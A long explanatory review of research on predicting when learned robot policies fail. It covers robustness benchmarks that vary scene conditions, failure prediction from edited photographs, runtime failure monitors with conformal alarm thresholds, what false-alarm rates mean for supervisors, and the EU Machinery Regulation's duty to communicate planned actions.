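A robot policy that almost always succeeds can fail most of the time after someone moves its camera. Researchers find such weaknesses by changing one thing about a scene, running the policy again and measuring how far its success rate falls. The results help developers decide what to fix, but there is much less evidence that they help end-users predict failures.

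### Changing one thing at a time

LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many VLAs complete more than 90% of them when the scene looks the way it did in training. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took 40 of these tasks and varied seven things:

- the camera's position and angle
- the arm's starting pose
- the quality of the image, by adding blur or fog
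- the layout, by adding clutter or moving the target object
- the lighting
- the wording of the instruction
- the textures of the table and the room

They tested ten VLAs. The table gives the success rates of three that look almost equally good when nothing changes, and the average fall across all ten:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | Average fall, ten policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
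| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% | |
| Camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% | 62 points |
| Starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% | 60 points |
| Image quality | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% | 40 points |
| Layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% | 30 points |
| Instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% | 25 points |
| Textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 23 points |

Few users would guess that a new tablecloth, which changes much of what the robot sees, does little harm on average, while starting with the arm in a different pose makes most runs fail.

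But the order partly reflects how large the researchers made each change. Some changes doubled the camera's distance from the scene or swung it far around to the side, and there is no common scale for judging how much dimming of the lights would be equally severe. The average also matters less to a particular user than which changes are likely in their kitchen, where a camera bolted to the wall may never move.

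Some of the differences between policies clearly come from having a second camera on the robot arm's wrist. OpenVLA-OFT has one, and a version without it succeeded only 16.8% of the time after changes to the main camera. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. When both views were black, success fell almost to zero.

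The layout results are more worrying. Adding clutter barely affected five of the policies, which suggests they had learned to focus on the right object. But success fell a lot when Fei and colleagues moved that object, and they conclude that the policies had memorised where things usually are.

The researchers retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, which raised its overall score from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera changed, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose changed. The new training data included no changes to the starting pose, and its camera angles were as little as 5 degrees from those in the test. The policy therefore improved most on test changes that closely resembled its new training data.

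### Whether the policies follow instructions

Rewording the instruction did less harm than most other changes. To check whether this was because the policies understand language well, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. It did about as well as before on one group of LIBERO tasks, which involve picking out an object, and got much worse only on the longest tasks.

They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. The success rate fell nearly to zero, and the arm usually fetched the original object. In one run, the instruction was to pick up the butter, but the arm picked up the soup. Presumably each scene had always come with the same request in training, so the policy could learn what to do from the picture alone.

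This is a serious problem for transparency because the instruction is the most obvious basis for a user's prediction. Someone who asks for the butter expects the arm to move towards it, and may put a hand where the soup is.

Fei and colleagues overstate the case when they say that the models tend to ignore instructions completely. The longest tasks did depend on the instruction. In a later benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added distracting content to the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success, and AVA-VLA did nearly as badly, while the other five policies kept roughly 60% to 73%. A policy that ignored the extra words would not have been affected by them. It seems that an instruction can disrupt OpenVLA-OFT's movements without reliably determining which object it picks up.

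### Newer policies and newer tests

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly. *ΔWAM* (2026), which describes a policy that also learns to predict future video, reports 87.8%, compared with 85.7% for π0.5. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1% for a policy that receives a demonstration of the task along with the instruction. The demonstration helped with most changes but made almost no difference when the layout changed, because the positions it showed no longer matched the scene.

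The weak spots also vary from one policy to another:

| | Overall | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.7% | 75.4% | 77.5% | 96.9% | 94.6% |
| RoboSeed | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Leap-VLA | 69.2% | 77.2% | 68.4% | 53.5% | 55.6% |

The middle row comes from *RoboSeed* (2026) and the last from *Leap-VLA* (2026). A user who learned from the first two robots that lighting hardly matters would be badly wrong about the third.

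The scores also depend on the test setup. *ΔWAM* lists a rerun of π0 that scored 69.4%, while Fei and colleagues had measured 53.6%. With a changed camera, π0 scored 61.0% in the rerun and 13.8% in the original test. The first two scores differ by about 16 points for a policy with the same name, so the 2-point gap between the top two policies looks unimportant.

Fei and colleagues ran every test in simulation, and they made the benchmark deliberately hard by leaving out altered scenes that all or most of the policies they tried had solved. A score of 87.8% therefore doesn't mean that a policy will succeed in 87.8% of ordinary kitchens.

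LIBERO-MOR covers more kinds of trouble, including faulty joint sensors and delayed commands. Chen and colleagues tested seven policies on 22 changes, each at three strengths, in a total of 93,800 runs. Success fell from between 79% and 97% in unaltered scenes to between 40% and 63% in altered ones. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, leaving the policies with about a third of their normal success on average. (Another benchmark, *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), concentrates on changes to the hardware.)

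Testing each change of scene at several strengths shows whether a policy gets worse gradually. As motion blur increased, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 61%, then 29%, then 2% of its normal level. Another policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% of its normal level throughout. With distracting instructions, OpenVLA-OFT failed almost completely even at the mildest strength. A supervisor might notice OpenVLA-OFT's gradual decline under blur and step in before it gets bad, but would have no such warning with distracting instructions.

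### Predicting failures from edited photographs

On a real robot, somebody has to change the lights or raise the table and then run the arm dozens of times. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, try to avoid most of this work. Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's weaknesses, and their method, RoboART, looks for them in edited photographs:

1. Take photographs from the start of ordinary runs and have an image-editing model add a change, such as a person standing close to the table. The editing model makes four versions, and a second model picks the best one or rejects them all.
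2. Feed the edited photograph to the policy and record the list of numbers, $\phi$, that its network computes partway through.
3. Measure how far this list is from those for ordinary photographs.
4. Flag the photograph as an anomaly if the distance is above a threshold. The predicted success rate is the share of photographs that stay below it.

The distance between an edited photograph $o$ and an ordinary one $o_i$ is

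$$1 - \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o_i)\|}$$

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. RoboART averages this over the few ordinary photographs that are closest to the edited one. Because the numbers come from the policy's own network, the same edit can look strange to one policy and normal to another.

The researchers set the threshold so that the share of ordinary photographs above it equals the policy's ordinary failure rate. If a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold flags 35% of ordinary photographs. If it then flags 70 of 100 photographs edited to show blue lighting, RoboART predicts a success rate of 30% under blue light.

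This is not guaranteed to work, because the 35% of ordinary photographs above the threshold might not come from the runs that failed, and an unusual image may not affect the policy. The researchers therefore checked the predictions with more than 500 trials on a real arm that grasped objects from a table. They tested two policies under twelve changes: three colours of light, three colours of table, four added objects, a person nearby and a different table height.

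RoboART's predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. It ranked the changes by harm fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. For the first policy, it correctly predicted that the table's height would matter much more than a person standing close by. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut real success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. Majumdar and colleagues point out that someone could plausibly have guessed the opposite, since the policy had trained on objects in many different positions.

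They describe the errors as roughly what chance would produce, since they estimated each real success rate from only about 20 runs. This is fair for the first policy but generous for the second. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, an estimate from 20 runs will be off by about 9 points on average. Chance could therefore account for nearly all of the first policy's 10-point error, but only about half of the second's 19-point error.

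Even rough predictions can help developers decide where to collect more data. The researchers recorded about an hour of new demonstrations under each of the three changes that RoboART predicted would harm the first policy most. After retraining, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often under those changes. It also improved under lighting and table colours that the new demonstrations had not included.

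Better image editing would fix some of RoboART's faults. Its edits can change the colour of the light without changing the shadows, and an object added to two camera views may not have a consistent shape. But when the researchers used real photographs of the altered scenes, the average errors were 20 and 21 points, so the editing may not be the main problem, although this comparison is noisy because they had only a fifth as many real photographs. RoboART also can't detect a change that doesn't appear in the image, such as a heavier can, and it uses only the first moment of each run.

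### What a few trials can establish

Suppose a company tests an arm 20 times under new lighting and it succeeds every time. If the arm's true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this happening is $(1-p)^{20}$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%$$

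So an arm with a perfect record over 20 runs may still fail about one time in seven. The limit shrinks slowly with more runs:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a robot policy never fails in testing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. After 20 runs without a failure, that limit is about 15%. This may be enough to decide whether to try out a robot whose worst failure is dropping a can, but 20 runs are far too few for a robot that might hit somebody.

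Comparing two conditions is harder still. If an arm succeeds in 18 of 20 runs under normal light and 14 of 20 under dim light, its measured success rate drops by 20 points, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the light had no effect. A developer who tests twelve changes with 20 runs each and reports the worst one will probably exaggerate its effect, because that result is likely to be partly bad luck.

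Simulated benchmarks largely avoid this problem by running thousands of trials. *RoboSeed* reports 1,050 successes in 1,599 scenes with a changed camera, which is enough to estimate the average success rate to within about 2 percentage points. But the policy attempted each scene only once, so the result gives little information about any particular camera position. A user whose camera stays in one place would need repeated runs from that position.

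### Why nobody can test every combination

In a real kitchen, the light may be dim on the same day that someone has bumped the camera. If two changes did their damage independently, a developer could predict their joint effect from separate tests. Let $s_0$ be the normal success rate, $s_A$ and $s_B$ the rates under each change alone, and $s_{AB}$ the rate under both. Independence would mean

$$s_{AB} = \frac{s_A\,s_B}{s_0}$$

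For example, if a policy normally succeeds 97% of the time, but only 60% with a moved camera and 77% with a blurred image, it should succeed about 48% of the time with both.

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes drawn from six of their factors, with 2,000 trials per pair. They left out the instruction because its scores were misleading. They measured interaction with a covariance that is negative exactly when $s_{AB}$ is below the value given by this formula, and it was consistently negative. Two changes together therefore tend to do more harm than their separate results suggest, so a user who knows only those results will expect too much of the robot.

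There are too many combinations of changes to test them all directly. Seven factors with five settings each give 78,125 combinations. At 20 runs per combination and 30 seconds per run, testing them all on a real arm would take about a year and a half of continuous work. The 22 changes in LIBERO-MOR have more than 4 million combinations even if each one is only on or off.

Testing only pairs of settings is realistic. Seven factors with five settings each form 525 pairs, which would take about 88 hours to test at the same rate. Such testing would miss any failure that occurs only when three factors change at once.

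A developer who only wants the overall failure rate can skip the combinations and test 300 scenes drawn at random from the place where the robot will work, with everything varying as it normally does. If the arm succeeds in all 300, its failure rate there is probably below 1%, however many factors are involved. This figure no longer applies if the place changes. The test also doesn't show which scenes cause the remaining failures, and sampling situations by behaviour, as RoCUS does, is better suited to finding those.

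### Summarising failures for supervisors

A robot in use produces a record of its failures that is usually far longer than anyone wants to read. Walker tested two ways to help supervisors with these records.

In the first, a mobile robot did chores such as putting a dirty cup in the sink. A program picked out key moments from its recordings, such as when the camera image changed a lot or the robot began a new step. A language model then narrated what the robot could see, what its body was doing and where it was in its plan. The 24 participants tried to work out when and why the robot had failed in four recordings. They were faster and more accurate with the narration than with plain video. Adding all the sensor readings to the video did not make them more accurate.

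The second study used recordings of a warehouse arm that picked items from crowded shelves with a suction gripper. Participants had to label everything that went wrong in each attempt, such as a lost suction seal or a collision with the shelf. A program trained on 192 labelled attempts suggested up to three labels and highlighted the parts of the recording that most influenced each suggestion.

Twelve people from university robotics labs and teams worked for ten minutes with this help and ten minutes without it. They found 74% of the problems with help and 59% without (p ≤ 0.009). In both cases, about the same share of their labels were correct, and they got through six recordings on average. The program was worse at the job than most participants, but even a wrong suggestion often led them to the right moment. Some suggestions were hard to check because they relied on data that the screen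 didn't show. One participant said the suggestions "will make me lazy in the long run" and preferred to work without them.

Both studies show that a good summary helps people diagnose past failures, but neither asked participants to predict the robot's next one. A supervisor who learns that an arm dropped a box because the suction seal broke on plastic wrapping might well expect trouble with the next wrapped box, but Walker didn't test this.

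Methods that sort failures into groups have the same gap. Gupta and colleagues used language models to group failures and compared the suggested causes with experts' explanations. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to recognise ten kinds of failure from a VLA's internal activity, mainly so that software can choose a correction. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) traces failures to the training demonstrations that influenced them, which is useful to someone who can retrain the robot.

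None of this work shows that it helps people predict failures. In the closest evidence, Sheidlower and colleagues found that descriptions of what had gone wrong in a task did not significantly improve people's predictions. Telling people which changes of scene cause failures might work better, because a user can see before the robot starts that, for example, someone has moved the camera.

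## Predicting failure while the robot is acting

Users can see some causes of failure before a run starts, such as a moved camera, but others appear only partway through. If someone has rotated a rope about its own axis before a robot arm folds it into a pretzel, the starting scene looks normal. The problem becomes visible when the arm lays one end down and the rope springs back. Runtime monitors can catch failures like this because they track the policy while it acts. In tests they have caught most failures, often early in the run, but with many false alarms. An alarm also gives the user little idea of what the robot will do next.

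### Unfamiliar scenes and scattered plans

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor for imitation policies that sample their movements, such as flow-matching ones. Such a policy plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first part and then plans again. FIPER learns only from successful runs, because causing failures on purpose can damage the robot and nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail.

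One of FIPER's two signals measures how unfamiliar the scene is. The policy's own network condenses each camera image into a list of numbers, and FIPER feeds this list, $O$, to two further networks. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change. The predictor $f$ has learned to reproduce the target's output on successful runs. The unfamiliarity score is the gap between them:

$$s(O) = \|f(O) - g(O)\|$$

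The predictor was trained only on scenes from successful runs, so the gap tends to be larger for other scenes. Using the policy's condensed list instead of the raw image helps because the list omits much of the visual detail that doesn't affect the policy.

The other signal measures how scattered the policy's plans are. At each planning step, FIPER has the policy generate between 30 and 256 alternative plans, depending on the task, each from different random numbers. For each moment in the plans, FIPER divides space into small boxes, counts how many plans put the robot's hand in each box, and calculates the entropy, which is higher when the plans are spread more evenly over more boxes. The score is the sum of these entropies.

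Römer and colleagues use entropy because variance, the more familiar measure of spread, can be misleading. Suppose the policy generates 32 plans for getting past a cup. If 16 pass 10 cm to the left of its centre and 16 pass 10 cm to the right, either option may work. The variance is 100 square centimetres and the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans instead spread evenly over the 20 cm in between, some go through the cup. The variance falls to about 33 square centimetres, although the policy is now more likely to fail. The entropy rises to 3 bits if the 20 cm is divided into eight intervals with the same number of plans in each.

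FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals are above their thresholds, because neither is reliable alone. A policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and its plans may vary widely but harmlessly where the people who demonstrated the task did it in different ways.

It also adds up each signal over a window of recent planning steps, so that one odd moment doesn't set it off. Monitors that used only the current moment wrongly flagged most of the successful runs, while those that added up everything since the start raised alarms much later. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so their totals end up higher even if nothing else distinguishes them, but by then a prediction isn't much use.

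### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Conformal prediction is a way to choose an alarm threshold from past runs. Suppose a developer records 19 successful runs, notes the highest score that each one reached, and is willing to accept a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. With $M$ runs and a tolerated rate of $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$th smallest of these scores, where

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$$

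This works because the highest score of a new successful run under the same conditions, when added to the 19 old scores, is equally likely to have any rank from 1st (lowest) to 20th. It exceeds the 18th smallest old score only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%. The developer doesn't need to know how the scores are distributed. FIPER sets a threshold for each of its signals in this way, and because it needs both signals to raise an alarm, it can't raise false alarms more often than either would alone.

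The 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the developer might have recorded. An unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low, and there is about an 8% chance that the true false-alarm rate will be above 20%. Small sets also limit how low the tolerated rate can go. Römer and colleagues had 10 successful runs for each real-world task, and with 10 runs the lowest rate that a single fixed threshold can guarantee is 1 in 11. Guaranteeing 1% would take 99 runs.

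The guarantee covers only successful runs that resemble the recorded ones. If the robot moves to a new kitchen, its scores may rise enough to set off the alarm even when the policy succeeds.

Conformal prediction also does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch, because the calculation includes no failed runs. A monitor that ignored the robot and produced a random number for each run would still satisfy the 10% guarantee, but it would raise an alarm in only about 10% of failed runs. Agia points out that a guarantee on detecting failures would require recordings of failures as well as successes.

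### How well FIPER predicted failures

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. In simulation, a robot arm pushed blocks into boxes of the same colour, an arm stacked blocks, and an agent pushed a T-shaped object into place. In the real world, an arm folded a rope and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. They caused extra failures by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair.

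The table compares FIPER with four existing methods. Two of these, PCA-kmeans and logpZO, measure only how unfamiliar the scene is. The other two examine only the actions. RND-A estimates how reliable they are, and STAC checks whether successive plans agree. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. Random guessing would score 50%.

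| Task | Test runs | FIPER | Best of the four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 66% | 67% (logpZO) |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 73% | 75% (PCA-kmeans) |
| Pushing the T | 300 | 71% | 71% (STAC) |
| Folding the rope | 20 | 85% | 67% (STAC) |
| Pushing the chair | 20 | 96% | 92% (logpZO) |
| Average | | 78% | 69% (logpZO) |

FIPER's lead comes mostly from the two real tasks, which had only 20 test runs each. On each simulated task, a different rival roughly matched or slightly beat it. But each of the four rivals did badly on at least one task, so a developer with a new task would have had good reason to choose FIPER. FIPER caught all ten failures with the rope, including the two caused by rotating it. All of these figures probably overstate performance a little, because every method used the window length and threshold type that had worked best across the same five tasks.

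When FIPER caught a failure, it raised the alarm on average 30% of the way through the maximum time allowed for the task, compared with 35% for logpZO and 42% for STAC. This is encouraging, but the figures measure time since the start of the run, not how much warning a person would get. If the arm drops a block a quarter of the way through the allowed time, an alarm at 30% counts as early but comes after the drop.

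The researchers report that FIPER predicted 91% of failures. That figure needs to be read together with the false alarms:

| Alarm when | Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Sensitive | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals are high | Conformal | 72% | 16% |
| Either signal is high | Sensitive | 100% | 95% |
| Either signal is high | Conformal | 98% | 82% |

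The 91% comes from a sensitive threshold without the conformal guarantee. The developer sets it separately for each moment of the run, so a run with dozens of planning steps has dozens of chances to exceed it. The conformal threshold used here also varies over time, but it limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. The conformal threshold caught fewer failures and caught them later, on average 47% of the way through the run.

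Even the conformal threshold produced more false alarms than the researchers had set it to allow. They averaged their results over tolerated rates from 1% to 10%, so the false-alarm rate should have been at most about 5.5%, but it was 16%. They attribute this to the many test runs in altered scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also suspect that calibrating on more runs, and on runs not used to train the unfamiliarity score, would have helped.

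Raising an alarm on either signal catches nearly all failures, but with the sensitive threshold it also flags 95% of successful runs, which makes the alarm almost meaningless. Römer and colleagues suggest that an "either" rule with a more conservative threshold could still suit robots that might injure someone. The version they recommend caught 93% of failures and flagged 57% of successful runs.

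### How many alarms would be real

False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs. Its monitor catches 91% of failures, as FIPER did, and flags 10% of successful runs, a lower false alarm rate than FIPER's. The monitor then catches about 46 failures but also flags 95 of the 950 successful runs, so only about a third of its alarms are real.

In general, if the robot fails in a share $p$ of its runs, and the monitor catches a share $d$ of failures and flags a share $f$ of successes, the share of alarms that are real is

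$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

The same calculation with the rates that Römer and colleagues measured gives worse results:

| Monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical (91% and 10%) | 46 | 95 | 32% |
| FIPER, sensitive threshold | 46 | 333 | 12% |
| FIPER, conformal threshold | 36 | 152 | 19% |
| Either signal, sensitive threshold | 50 | 903 | 5% |

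This may underrate FIPER, because the researchers deliberately altered many of the test scenes. FIPER would probably raise fewer false alarms in a workplace that rarely changes, but a developer would need to measure the rate there to be sure.

The formula implies that as a robot improves, a larger share of the same monitor's alarms will be false. If the robot failed in 40% of its runs, the hypothetical monitor would raise 364 real alarms and 60 false ones, so 86% of its alarms would be real. If the robot improved until it failed in only 5% of its runs, two out of three alarms would be false. The false-alarm rate would then have to fall to about 4.8% for even half of the alarms to be real. A supervisor who had learned to respect the alarm could reasonably learn to ignore it after the robot improved.

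The absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. Of the roughly 860 runs in which the hypothetical monitor raises no alarm, only 4 or 5 fail, or about 0.5%, compared with 5% of all runs. A person supervising several robots could use this to decide which ones to leave alone, even if most alarms are false.

Whether earlier warnings are worth more false alarms depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. Römer and colleagues contrast a surgical assistant, where an early warning may justify many false alarms, with a warehouse, where a misplaced object is often harmless and someone has to check every alarm by hand.

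### Monitoring a robot that does many tasks

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER only on policies that had each learned a single task, and they leave VLAs to future work. A VLA is harder to monitor because people will ask it to do things it was never trained on, and a monitor that treats unfamiliarity as a warning sign may raise an alarm at every such request.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that looks for signs of failure common to many tasks. It reads the list of numbers that the VLA computes in its last layer, just before producing a movement. When the researchers plotted these lists for one VLA, those from failing runs clustered in the same region even when the tasks differed. In one run, the lists stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

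SAFE turns this pattern into a score with a network of only one or two layers. Unlike FIPER, it has to learn from failed runs as well as successful ones. The researchers trained it on some tasks and tested it on others. With a real arm, for example, they recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks and left 3 of those tasks out of the training.

The main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, which would be 50% by chance. Averaged over the simulated tests, the two versions of SAFE reached 77% and 78% on new tasks, compared with 74% for the best competing method. On tasks from the training set, they reached 81% and 82%, again only slightly ahead of the best competing method. Two monitors that learn what normal scenes look like, including logpZO, lost more of their accuracy on new tasks than SAFE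 did.

A score of 78% is useful but far from dependable, since the monitor gets more than one in five such comparisons wrong. Its conformal threshold also comes from tasks in the training set, so the limit on false alarms doesn't strictly apply to the new tasks SAFE is meant for.

SAFE can nevertheless catch a kind of failure that people find baffling. In two of its examples, it raised an alarm when a robot missed an object but carried on with the placing movement, as the one in *LIBERO-RECOVER* did. The policy showed no sign of changing course, but its internal activity had changed enough for SAFE to detect.

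The researchers trained SAFE by labelling each run as a success or a failure, and this label applied to every moment in it. But most failed runs begin well. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the label counts the successful grasp as part of the failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, try to find where the failure begins without asking anyone to mark the moment. Their training procedure has two goals:

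- The highest score in a failed run should be above the highest score in a successful run. This leaves the network free to decide which moment in the failed run was the worst.
- Within a failed run, the average score after the sharpest rise should be above the average before it. This encourages the score to stay low during the normal part of the run and jump when things go wrong.

In Park and colleagues' tests on three VLAs, the method's balanced accuracy was up to 11.7 points higher than that of the best competing method trained on labelled runs. They also report that its alarms came close to when human annotators judged the failure to have begun. This timing could help a user find the cause, since an alarm at the moment of a bad grasp directs attention to the grasp.

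### Erratic robots and stalled robots

Agia's thesis includes a monitor called Sentinel, which is based on the observation that robots fail in two different ways. Some behave erratically, for instance by switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Others move smoothly but don't complete the task, because they stall, drift away or put the object in the wrong place. A monitor has to catch erratic movement quickly, because it can knock things over within moments, but it usually has more time to detect a stall.

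Sentinel uses one program to detect erratic movement and another to detect stalling. The first is STAC, which Römer and colleagues compared with FIPER. Each new plan overlaps in time with the part of the previous plan that the robot has not yet carried out. STAC generates many versions of both plans and measures how much the two sets differ over the overlap. To detect stalling, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, which gives written answers to questions about images. The model receives video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and answers whether the robot is failing.

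Each program catches failures that the other misses. In simulated tests where most failures were stalls, STAC caught 44% and the full system caught 93%. In 10 failed and 10 successful runs of a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught 8 failures, the vision-language model caught 9, and together they caught all 10, with one false alarm.

Vision-language models have clear limits as judges of success. When Agia's group gave GPT-4o a single image from a box-closing task, it classified every run as a failure, even the successful ones. With video, it correctly identified 91% of successful runs but only 77% of failures. It also took an average of 14 seconds to respond. That may be fast enough when a robot has stalled, but it is too slow when a car is heading for a stopped truck and the driver has only a few seconds to brake.

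Sentinel raises an alarm when *either* program detects a failure, the same rule that worked badly for FIPER's signals. How well this rule works depends on how often each signal raises a false alarm on its own. If two signals flag shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of successful runs, an "either" rule flags at least the larger of the two shares and at most $f_1 + f_2$. In the box-closing task, STAC flagged 6% of successful runs and the vision-language model 9%, and together they flagged 13%. FIPER's unfamiliarity signal flagged more than half of successful runs by itself, so any "either" rule that included it would also flag more than half. A developer who wants at most 10% false alarms from two signals can set each signal's threshold to allow at most 5%.

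A monitor's measured accuracy also depends on who tests it. Agia reports a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC on the T-pushing task. Römer and colleagues used recordings from the same project and measured 71%, with STAC missing about half of the failures. One likely reason is that Agia adds up STAC's scores from the start of the run, while Römer and colleagues used a short window, which usually gives earlier alarms but less accuracy. They also argue that STAC flags ordinary decisions as confusion. If a policy could pick up either of two blocks and then settles on one, its new plans differ sharply from its old ones even though nothing is wrong.

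Generating many plans at every step is also slow for a large network. In *SAFE*'s measurements, producing ten plans instead of one made one VLA take about 1.5 times as long and another 2.2 times as long. This delay can make the robot perform worse, because the scene changes while the policy is still computing.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this extra computation by comparing the robot's next plan with the unused part of the previous one. It divides the mismatch by the speed of the movement, because a one-centimetre mismatch matters more when the arm is inserting a peg than when it is sweeping across a table. It also smooths the result heavily, because plans sometimes change in successful runs too. A second signal measures how far the VLA's internal activity is from its activity on the training data. The alarm goes off when either signal is high.

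Seligmann and colleagues tested this on two VLAs and six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each policy. Each signal did well on some tasks and poorly on others, and the combination was more consistent. They scored monitors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over different thresholds. On a task with cups, the combination scored 0.93 with one VLA and 0.63 with the other. Some of this gap may exist because the VLAs failed at different rates, which affects the share of alarms that are real. Either way, a user who found the alarms trustworthy on one robot could not assume the same of another robot doing the same job.

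### What a person can do with an alarm

A supervisor who gets an alarm from FIPER learns only that the current run will probably fail. The alarm improves her prediction of the outcome while she may still be able to change it, which no success rate or failure map made before deployment can do. But she still doesn't know whether the arm is about to drop the vase, swing sideways or stop. If the alarm prompts her to reach in to catch the vase and the arm swings, it could injure her hand.

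Some designs could make the alarm more specific. Sentinel's two programs respond to different problems, so a display could show which one had raised the alarm. The user might then stand back from an erratic robot and walk over to help a stalled one. The alarm could also name the kind of failure, using the network that Podolinsky and colleagues trained to classify failures. Sentinel's vision-language model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and a developer could show users this text. However, the text would be a separate model's guess from video, not an account of what happened inside the policy. Agia accepts that monitoring can prevent unsafe outcomes without explaining why a policy behaves as it does.

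Developers also have to decide what the robot should do when the alarm goes off. *SAFE* mentions stopping, backtracking and asking for help. Stopping is the easiest of these to predict, and it gives a person time to look, so false alarms do less harm. But stopping isn't always safe. If an arm freezes while tipping a pan of hot water, someone has to act immediately, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger.

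These monitors predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt or startle someone. If a monitor raised an alarm during a near miss with a worker and the robot then finished its task, the alarm would count as false in every accuracy figure above. Training can make this worse, because a monitor like SAFE learns to give low scores to everything in successful runs, including near misses. For a robot that works close to people, developers would need to label runs by what happened to the people as well as by task success.

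The experiments with FIPER, SAFE and Sentinel compared alarms with the recorded outcomes of runs. They did not measure whether supervisors took over at the right moments, or whether the alarms changed how much people trusted the robot. People who hear two false alarms for every real one may stop responding, while people with a very good monitor may stop watching the robot and rely on the alarm, even for dangers it wasn't designed to detect. A false alarm may sometimes help by making someone look, as wrong suggestions did in Walker's warehouse study, although participants in that study could replay the recording, which a supervisor beside a moving arm can't do.

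A test with people would not be hard to design. Participants could supervise a robot with a known failure rate, some with the help of an alarm and some without, and the experimenter could vary how often the alarm was wrong. It would be useful to measure how many failures people prevented, how often they interrupted a run that would have succeeded, and what they expected the robot to do when they stepped in.

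## European rules on telling people what a machine will do

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require some machines sold in Europe to communicate their planned actions to their operators. It replaces a directive from 2006. Before selling a robot there, a manufacturer doesn't have to test whether people can predict what it will do. The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on information and human oversight, but since a 2026 amendment those rules no longer apply directly to machinery.

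### The duty to communicate planned actions

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation sets health and safety requirements for machines. One of them concerns machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt such a machine to respond appropriately to people and to communicate its planned actions comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why".

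This provision is weaker than a legal duty to make robots predictable. It is one of several ergonomic principles that manufacturers must take into account when reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. A display that calmed operators without helping them predict the robot's actions would arguably serve that purpose.

The duty also covers only operators, meaning people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The regulation has a separate term, "exposed person", for anyone in the danger zone. Manufacturers must protect exposed persons from injury but don't have to tell them what the machine is about to do. Someone who picks orders in the next aisle is probably not an operator, even if the robot's arm passes close to her all day.

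The regulation does not cover some learned robots. It excludes cars, so it would not have covered the Teslas that US regulators investigated. It also excludes machines built for temporary use in research laboratories and many household appliances, which could include some home robots.

### Whether a trained robot is "self-evolving"

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, reports considerable debate about the term among AI practitioners and legal experts. It argues that the term covers far more in the regulation than many technologists might assume. Intertek would get more work from a broad reading, but the term is ambiguous.

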